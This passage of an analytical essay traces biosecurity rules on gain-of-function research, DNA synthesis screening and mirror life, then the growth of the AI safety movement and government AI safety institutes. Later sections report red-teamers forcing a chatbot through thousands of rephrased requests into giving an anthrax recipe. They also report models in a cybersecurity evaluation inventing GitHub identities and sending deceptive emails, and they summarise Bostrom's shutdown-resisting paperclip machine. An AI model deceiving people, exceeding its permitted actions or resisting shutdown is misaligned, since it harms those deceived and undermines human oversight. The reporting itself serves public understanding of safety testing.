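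The scope of the ban is also unclear. Under a footnote, the possible benefits of some research, such as help in developing vaccines, "should be weighed against" the possible harm. Somebody must therefore judge how bad an experiment's consequences might be before the ban applies, and Lipsitch and Fouchier had disagreed on that very question. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules for more than a decade, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Martonicz (2026) reports a related fear that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

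The movement for oversight deserves a good deal of credit for the 2014 pause, because its members had defined the problem and had a proposal ready when laboratory accidents drew attention to the problem. The movement had much less influence on the 2025 ban. Politicians angry about Covid-19 made that decision, and they applied the biologists' term "gain of function" more widely than many of the biologists wanted.

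### Companies that wrote their own rules

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and one of them said they meant it as a warning. Some DNA companies had already begun to check orders. Typically, software compares the requested sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, an expert looks at any match, and the company asks the customer for more information before deciding whether to fill the order.

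In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a small, harmless piece of smallpox DNA by mail, which embarrassed the DNA synthesis industry. That year, the federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended common standards for screening orders and suggested requiring federally funded scientists to buy from companies that met them.

Companies acted first, though not together. According to Epstein and colleagues, a group of German firms circulated a code of conduct in 2008 under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper system with no human review. Critics thought it weaker than what many firms were already doing, and the two manufacturers withdrew it within months. The German firms adopted their code on November 3, 2009. Sixteen days later, five other firms, including the two that had proposed the cheaper system, founded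 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium with a very similar protocol that also used human experts.

The companies wanted to prevent misuse, but they also hoped to shape any regulation before something went wrong. They had seen Congress pass a 2004 law on smallpox with a definition so broad that it arguably covered the vaccine.

In October 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance largely consistent with the consortium's protocol. Some people in the industry considered the guidance less strict than their existing practices. The guidance and the protocol coexisted for more than a decade, with little enforcement of either.

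### The grant condition arrives, disappears and returns

The 2006 idea of screening became policy in 2024. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI had told officials to make screening a condition of research grants. Under the resulting framework, federally funded life scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that screened. The requirement was due to start on April 26, 2025. President Trump's order of May 5 withdrew it and gave officials 90 days to write a better one.

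They took eighteen months. Meanwhile, the government's web page on the policy, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, stated only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who did not know which rules applied, or whether the older voluntary guidance was still in effect. The screening policy lapsed because the Trump administration wanted its own version and was slow to write it, though neither administration opposed screening.

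The new policy came out on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, finds it stronger than its predecessor in several ways:

| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Federally funded life scientists | Federally funded life scientists |
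| Who checks suppliers | Nobody | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST verifies the screening software and tests suppliers |
| How long suppliers keep records | Eight years | Three years | Eight years |
| Penalty | None | Grant conditions, with no settled way to check compliance | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| Status | Updated in 2023 | Ended by the 2025 order | Phased in until October 2027 |

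NIST, the US standards agency, has most of the work under the new rules on synthetic DNA but no guarantee of the money to do it. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the agency would get enough funding. In the same article, Gronvall called screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

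### How much of the market screens

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has long said that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity for making genes. This is the industry's own figure, and because it measures capacity, it does not show how many companies screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) gives no percentage, but reports that the major suppliers, including some of the largest in China, commonly screened by 2024, while smaller ones were inconsistent. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both their orders and their customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*), so the share is presumably lower now.

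Even companies that screen may not do it well. In 2024 three researchers, including Kevin Esvelt of MIT, reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested had filled orders the researchers thought should have raised concern. The consortium called the test misleading, arguing that the companies had checked the customer correctly because they knew the orders came from a well-known MIT laboratory. Both sides have a point, since orders from a respected laboratory test a company's software better than they test how it would treat a stranger. The software also needs regular updating. In 2025 a team that included Microsoft and several DNA companies found that some screening tools missed proteins redesigned by AI, and developed a patch that caught 97 per cent of them.

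A rule tied to federal grants doesn't cover research funded in other ways. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many companies that sell to universities will probably screen all their customers, because running two systems costs more than running one, but a company that sells only to private customers doesn't have that incentive to screen.

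### Who wants a law

Much of the regulated industry wants to make screening compulsory. In June 2026 an open letter called for legislation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the letter's signatories as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA companies. Careful firms pay for experts and software while their less careful competitors do not, and a law would make them all pay. All of them would also suffer if somebody used mail-order DNA to hurt people. Mehta and Hopkins warn that established companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a badly written law could protect them from competition.

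Specialists' views have also changed. Gronvall praised the voluntary guidance in 2010 and argued against anything stricter, but in 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have required DNA suppliers to obtain certification. The state's technology trade group opposed the bill, saying the matter needed a federal law, and the sponsors withdrew it. Some biologists still think screening is mostly for show, because universities already supervise the people who buy the DNA.

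In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen, and would set up audits and tests. A House bill followed on August 31 and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already asking the next one to merge them. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the Washington advocacy group ARI, argued that only a statute could prevent "policy whiplash between administrations". The eighteen-month gap has since supported that argument.

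Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, similar to the voluntary American guidance of 2023. In August 2026 Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* reported that the government planned tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis. The European Union may go further. Its proposed Biotech Act, which the European Commission published in December 2025, would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled in an argument over genetically modified organisms.

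Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, and call the present a window of opportunity in Kingdon's sense. The count overstates the progress because it includes letters, reports, a press release and failed bills. Only the 2024 framework and the two executive orders significantly changed what scientists had to do, and the second order undid the framework. Screening would probably exist without the biosecurity movement, since companies had their own reasons to start it. The movement's contribution is clearer in the grant condition, which biosecurity advisers recommended eighteen years before any administration adopted it.

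### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to build such cells, feared that immune systems might fail to recognize it and that natural predators might not keep it in check. They thought that making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

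Nineteen months later, the July 2026 policy included "creation of mirror organisms" in the research that the American government will not fund. The May 2025 executive order behind the policy had listed the same seven outcomes without mentioning mirror life, so someone added it during drafting. The government would have banned gain-of-function research without the 38 scientists, but it almost certainly would not have included mirror organisms.

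This was much faster than anything that followed the flu experiments, probably mainly because the warning came when hardly any laboratory depended on grants for building mirror bacteria and no company sold a product based on them. The warning also came from people who might have done the work themselves, as in 1974, and it left them free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. 虎嗅网 reports that scientists disagree over whether a ban is appropriate at this stage, and that no government has prohibited the research by law. The American rule covers only federal money, and no one determined to do the research has tested it yet.

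### What biologists had that programmers lacked

Officials already regarded biologists as authorities on biology. Berg wrote his letter after the National Academy of Sciences asked him to look into recombinant DNA, and nobody in government claimed to know more about the subject than he did. The cypherpunks, by contrast, were challenging the NSA, which claimed to know more about encryption than they did and kept much of its knowledge secret. But credentials helped biologists most when they agreed. After 2011 they were divided, and both camps had enough distinguished members that credentials gave neither an advantage.

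The biologists also had one dominant funder, the NIH, which could threaten their grants to make them adopt a rule within two years of being asked. No agency could have done this to programmers, because none pays for most of the world's software. But the NIH was awkwardly placed to police research it had chosen to fund, and it lost much of the Asilomar scientists' trust by failing to send more projects for review after 2017. Private donors, including the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, have paid for much of the recent campaigning, but they cannot set the conditions of a federal grant.

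Finally, biologists could add new duties to existing institutions. University biosafety committees date from the 1970s, and since the early 2000s the federal government has licensed laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. By contrast, open-source developers had to persuade European lawmakers to create the category of steward, and the patent office they wanted to restrain was not accountable to any parliament.

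These advantages made rules easy to create but did not make them last. A president can rewrite a grant condition as easily as an agency can write one, and the Asilomar guidelines have survived largely because the scientists bound by them no longer had much reason to object. Grant conditions also don't cover the private laboratories that many specialists worry about most. According to the first footnote of the July 2026 policy, stopping dangerous research nationwide would require a new statute. Biologists helped defeat such a statute in 1977, when NIH funded nearly all the research in question.

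## AI safety from mailing lists to laboratories, 2000–2022

The people who first worried about AI had no agency like the NIH to ask for rules, and hardly any officials shared their concern. The concern dated back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in an essay, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Over the next forty years, people who agreed with him wrote essays and novels but founded almost no organizations.

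The first organization came out of mailing lists for transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of the human body and mind with technology. Yudkowsky, then a self-taught 20-year-old writer, was active on several of them. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first email on SL4, a list about superintelligent machines and threats to humanity, to February 6, 2000. On July 27 that year, Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The circle overlapped with the cypherpunks, two of whom, Hal Finney and Wei Dai, later wrote on LessWrong, the forum that became the community's main meeting place.

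Histories of the movement give different dates for several events. Campos and Schiff write that MIRI turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, but MIRI dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, and he published a long paper on "Friendly AI" in 2001. Campos and Schiff also date the founding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to 2003, though it opened in 2005, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to 2013, though it came out in 2014.

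| Started | Organization | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Singularity Institute (MIRI since 2013) | Theory of how to control a machine smarter than people |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute | Academic research on threats to humanity, until Oxford closed it in April 2024 |
| 2009 | LessWrong | Online essays and debate |
| 2010 | DeepMind | AI company, part of Google since 2014 |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours | Career advice for effective altruists |
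| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Conferences, open letters and research grants |
| December 2015 | OpenAI | AI laboratory, at first a non-profit |
| 2021 | Anthropic | AI company founded by former OpenAI staff |

Effective altruism brought people into AI safety who had never used the mailing lists. Several of its founders were Oxford philosophers who compared charities by the good they did per dollar, and some members applied the same calculation to the distant future. If human extinction would prevent billions of future lives, spending money to make it even slightly less likely seems to do a great deal of good per dollar.

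Bostrom's book brought the argument to a wider public. He imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were capable enough, it would seize metal and power to make more of them, and it would resist being switched off because then it would make none. It would do this without hating anybody, and nearly any other goal would give it the same reasons. The difficulty of giving a machine goals that include everything people care about became known as the alignment problem. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

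The following January, the Future of Life Institute brought academics and company researchers together in Puerto Rico. An open letter that came out of the meeting called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and most of its first round of grants, about $7 million, went to 37 research teams.

A second conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Participants agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. One was that developers should cooperate so that competition would not lead them to cut corners on safety. The heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, signed them. No agency could turn the principles into grant conditions, as the NIH had done with the biologists' recommendations.

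### How the community spread its ideas

The fullest account of how these ideas spread is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. In an interview published as *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed recalls noticing this small, close-knit community as a student at Berkeley. She decided to study it in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was giving it large sums of money. She said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*) that she started with the grants of his FTX Future Fund and the website of 80,000 Hours. The team then analysed four activities through which members produced and shared ideas. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography. Ahmed has also mentioned interviews, but these seem to belong to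 a second project, on the daily work of alignment researchers. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, described the two projects together.

The first activity was building a community online, through forums and career advice. Ahmed and her colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and ends up building language models at a company. The career advice site 80,000 Hours helped with the last step by listing jobs at the leading AI companies. It also ranked problems by importance, tractability and neglect, and AI safety scored well partly because so few people worked on it. On the forums, moderators and members decided whose ideas counted. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, LessWrong moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and members vote posts up or down.

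Forecasts gave people a reason to change careers soon. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a rough guide to how much computation it might take to train a model capable of transforming the economy, then projected when somebody could afford it. She estimated a 50 percent chance of such a model by about 2050, and two years later moved that date to about 2040.

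Research papers connected the community to mainstream computer science. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, turned Bostrom's fears into problems that engineers could work on. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or hide a mess rather than clean it up. About 5,000 works have cited the paper, according to a comment on *What Holds AI Safety Together*. Publishing in mainstream venues also changed what safety research covered. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 97 per cent had appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues. Catastrophic risks, which were central to the movement's public argument, hardly appeared in these papers.

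Prizes attracted people who did not yet have jobs in the field. In early 2022 Christiano's Alignment Research Center asked for ways to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even when a false answer would please its users. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. That September the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views about AI, but FTX collapsed in November before the fund had awarded any of this money.

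The study is more convincing on how the community sustained itself than on how much influence it had. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, such as researchers on AI bias, so they could not show which of the four activities made the difference. Ahmed also criticizes the movement and considers many of its claims speculative. But her interviews are useful on funding. She told Hendrix that some professors took Future Fund grants to get a term off teaching and never asked what ideas lay behind them.

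### Three companies

DeepMind's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most mental work, when few investors took the idea seriously. One of them, Shane Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to the movement, also invested early.

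OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind, which Google owned by then. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. They launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel and others, but most of the money never arrived. OpenAI later reported donations of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

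Given those figures, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, announced in March 2017, looks more important than its defenders suggest. It was roughly a fifth of everything the non-profit received, and about twice the $14.7 million that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The grant also put Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Still, Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 shows that OpenAI could attract large sums from investors with no stake in the movement once it had results.

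Anthropic's early money came mostly from the movement. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, saying they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Tallinn led a first investment round of $124 million. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, supplied $500 million of the $580 million second round, or about 70 per cent of the money from both rounds. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took his seat.

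### What early advocacy had produced by the end of 2022

The movement had given AI researchers much of their vocabulary for discussing dangerous machines. The most successful term was "alignment". Another term, "corrigibility", means that an AI system allows people to correct it or switch it off. Campos and Schiff note that researchers kept using such terms after language models had replaced the kinds of AI that MIRI had in mind.

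The AI safety movement had also built a small research field. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still called AI safety a nascent community, with regular workshops at the main AI meetings but no independent conference. Many safety researchers moved between universities and companies. Amodei and Christiano had each led safety work at OpenAI, and DeepMind had its own safety team.

People inside the companies could sometimes get commitments in writing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. This commitment was one of the strongest any AI company had made, but no government could enforce it, and OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a project qualified.

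Very little of this became law. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles, but the resolution imposed no duties on anyone. In its 2021 AI strategy, the British government acknowledged a long-term risk from AGI that did not share human goals. In December 2022 Congress ordered a federal assessment of catastrophic risks, including those from new technologies, but did not restrict any developer. The Future of Life Institute had been pressing the European Union to include general-purpose AI in its planned AI Act, but the Act did not pass until 2024.

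The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Some White House officials who worked on technology and China had come from a Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy founded with a $55 million grant in 2019. The centre's researchers had studied chip controls in detail, so the movement may deserve some credit for having a proposal ready. But the government's main concern was China's military, and it might well have acted without the centre's research.

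Advocates had put far more effort into technical research than into legislation, and before ChatGPT few legislators would have had a reason to listen. Even in 2024, Frazier judged in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that regulation had not substantially changed the AI companies' long-term ambitions. MIRI judges its own record more harshly, writing that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

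### The charge that the warnings sped up AI

Some critics think the movement was counterproductive. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that people who warned that AI would soon be immensely powerful persuaded ambitious entrepreneurs to build it. He belonged to the rationalist community in the early 2010s and writes partly from memory.

Landau-Taylor argues that the movement did more than inspire the AI companies. Thiel and Tallinn funded DeepMind when it most needed money. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever attended the Puerto Rico conference, signed its letter and co-founded OpenAI within the year. From 2015 the leaders of AI companies spoke and recruited at effective altruist conferences, and most of the movement's leaders did not publicly turn against the companies until 2022. Landau-Taylor adds that the movement's leaders could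 have foreseen the result. In 2013 he asked two of them, including the head of MIRI, whether publicity might speed up the research they feared. He recalls that both thought it quite possible and offered no argument that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

People with very different politics have said that the AI safety movement helped bring about the companies building advanced AI. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the movement and now attacks it from the left, told Hendrix that the profit motive cannot explain why these companies exist. In Torres's view, Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but the founders were pursuing an idea about superintelligence that they had taken from the movement. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", citing his help with DeepMind's funding and his role in the decision to start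 OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who had spent years trying to prevent this, but the details match other accounts.

The movement's technical work may have contributed as much as its warnings. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to specify in code. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised until that program rated it highly. About 900 choices were enough. The researchers wanted a safer way to tell machines what people want, but the method also made language models much easier to sell. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used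 the same method.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Defenders reply that powerful AI was coming regardless. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognize images, and a team at Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Neither group needed Yudkowsky to motivate it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT, because training a language model then took only a few graphics chips.

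That fact also supports the critics. Many laboratories could have afforded the experiment, but OpenAI did it first, in 2018, and then invested far more than its rivals in making the same kind of model larger. Amodei helped to lead that work, and several of his co-authors on the GPT-3 paper followed him to Anthropic. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 and Anthropic had one by the summer of 2022, but both companies kept them from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, its competitors hurried to follow. The movement may therefore have considerably influenced the timing, even if somebody would eventually have built the same thing.

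A second reply is that safety research would have started later without the movement. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) compares AI with the early internet, whose designers often neglected security. Adding protection late in a system's design costs more than building it in from the start, and is sometimes impossible. Early work can also set a field's habits. The forty years of inaction after Wiener's warning support this reply, since they show that the idea did not produce a research programme by itself. Defenders also argue that OpenAI and Anthropic care more about these risks than companies without roots in the movement, such as Meta.

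The two replies seem to conflict, because if other people would have built the technology, others might have worked on safety as well. But a company can expect to earn money from a more capable model, while much safety research has no buyer, so capability research would probably have found replacements more quickly. It is harder to judge whether the early safety work was worth whatever acceleration came with it, and people inside the movement have had the same doubt. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes because its staff could not tell whether it was reducing the danger or helping to speed up AI.

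On present evidence, the charge is strongest for Anthropic, whose founders, purpose and early funding came largely from the movement. It is fairly strong for OpenAI, although Altman's email shows that rivalry with Google also mattered. It is weaker for DeepMind, since Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build AGI and might have found another investor. It is weakest for the underlying technology, which drew on decades of university research and on cheaper computing. A speed-up of a few years is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

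Better evidence could narrow the range. Records of DeepMind's search for investors in 2010 would show whether anyone besides Thiel was willing to back it. The founders' private messages are more useful than their later interviews, because people tend to describe their motives more favorably in hindsight. Career histories of the first few hundred employees could show how many came through the movement, and whether they had offers from Google or a university at the time.

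The best test of timing would be whether a laboratory with no ties to the movement was close to the same results on its own before May 2020. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper that month, and afterward every competitor knew that making models larger worked. For safety, the test would be whether companies with no such ties hired people to study catastrophic risks before ChatGPT, or only once governments had begun to ask about them.

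## AI safety summits, government institutes and company promises since 2023

Governments began asking about catastrophic risks from AI in the spring of 2023. Tens of millions of people had tried ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4, which was noticeably better at exams and programming. Ministers and legislators needed a view on a technology that few of them had studied. Kingdon would call this a policy window, and AI safety advocates had proposals ready. Christiano's Alignment Research Center, for example, had tested GPT-4 before its release, so officials could see that outside checks were possible.

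Two open letters in 2023 brought publicity to AI safety. In the first, published on March 22, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed. No pause followed, but a year later Frazier found officials in Washington, London and Brussels voicing concerns that had started with the AI safety community. The second letter, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco on May 30, put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it partly because it made no specific request, and after that ministers could raise the subject without seeming eccentric.

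Advocates and company heads also met political leaders in person. Vice President Kamala Harris met four AI chief executives at the White House on May 4, and later that month the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis at Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, traces Britain's AI institute to the Downing Street meeting. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The policy writer Anton Leicht more broadly credits Sunak's repeated encounters with prominent safety advocates.

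Neither account mentions that Sunak's government had already announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April, mainly to help Britain build and adopt the technology. In June it put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay warning against a race to "God-like AI". Under him, the taskforce turned to testing models for danger. The advocates probably redirected money the government had already decided to spend, which was still a considerable achievement.

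### The British institute

Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. No statute created the institute, and it is part of a government department, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament. Companies let it test their models voluntarily.

The UK's AI Safety Institute survived the change of government when Labour won the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), directed it towards national security and crime. The government said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. It would still work on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so the change was a bigger loss for people worried about discrimination than for those worried about catastrophe.

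The AI Security Institute had about 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star, though the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff alone. Several came from the circles that had worried about AI before 2023. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down much higher pay at AI companies. Hogarth, now the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute.

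Much of the institute's work is attacking AI systems to find out what they will do. In one session that a reporter watched, four staff asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of variations on the request until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The institute reports such failures to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. The institute says it has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

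In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it held back from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing, and it published results within six days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that in July 2026 two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during the institute's cybersecurity evaluations. They invented GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to maintainers of real software. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, and it is now adding monitoring.

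Britain's institute is the movement's most durable constructive win of 2023, but it produces knowledge and advice, not rules. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and companies do not tell it how they train their best models. It also keeps much of its research private. Without the advocates, Britain would probably still have set up an AI body, but one that did more to promote the industry and less to test its models.

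### The American order and the office that outlived it

On October 30, 2023, two days before Sunak's summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its strictest rule applied to any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly five times the outside estimates for GPT-4. The developer had to tell the government how it was training the model, how it protected the finished model from theft, and what its safety tests found. Reporting was compulsory because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

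Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts the order among the successes of the movement's insider strategy. *Politico* provided evidence for this in December 2023, when it reported that RAND, a research organization that had received money from Open Philanthropy, had played a key part in the drafting. But the White House had its own reasons to act, including China and a wish not to repeat its slow response to social media. Most of the long order also dealt with other matters, such as consumer protection and federal hiring.

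President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the movement's only compulsory policy win in the United States after less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule but had not finished it.

The US AI Safety Institute survived Trump's repeal of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI because the order had not created it. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the institute separately, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety", and told it to focus on national security and protect American companies from burdensome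 foreign rules.

For a while the centre seemed to be gaining influence under its new name. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it models to test before release. On June 2 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in this order resemble those in the earlier order he had revoked, although the review is voluntary and mostly concerns hacking.

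But the new system gave the main decisions to others. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using tests that may be classified. The White House settled the details with the largest companies in August and declined to publish them. Nolan's sources said that models anyone can download appeared to be left out. Opposite camps objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook only companies can read does not work, while Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

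The centre has since declined. Its director in April lasted only days. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that the next one resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST temporarily in charge. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also taken a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

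In June 2026 the administration took its strongest action on AI safety by imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market. It did this without using the centre or the voluntary review, relying instead on the kind of control the cypherpunks had fought throughout the 1990s. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the administration then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before letting them return.

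### What budget, statute and party support contributed

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Names so far | Two | Three |
| Basis in statute | None | None |
| Money | £360 million in all, by The Star's account | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
| Change of government | Labour kept and renamed it | Trump kept and renamed it, with a narrower remit |
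| Leadership in 2026 | An interim director | Two directors gone, then an acting one |
| Publication | Publishes some results, keeps others private | Has stopped publishing |

Neither office has a statute behind it, so legislation cannot explain why the British institute has done better. Money explains part of the difference. ABC News puts the British budget at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American one, which suggests that the £360 million covers several years. An office with that much money can employ a hundred people and attack a new model within a week. But the budgets also result from political support, so nobody can neatly separate the two causes. Both large British parties wanted the institute. In Washington, Trump's officials inherited an office that Biden's had named and staffed, and one of them could reduce its role without closing it.

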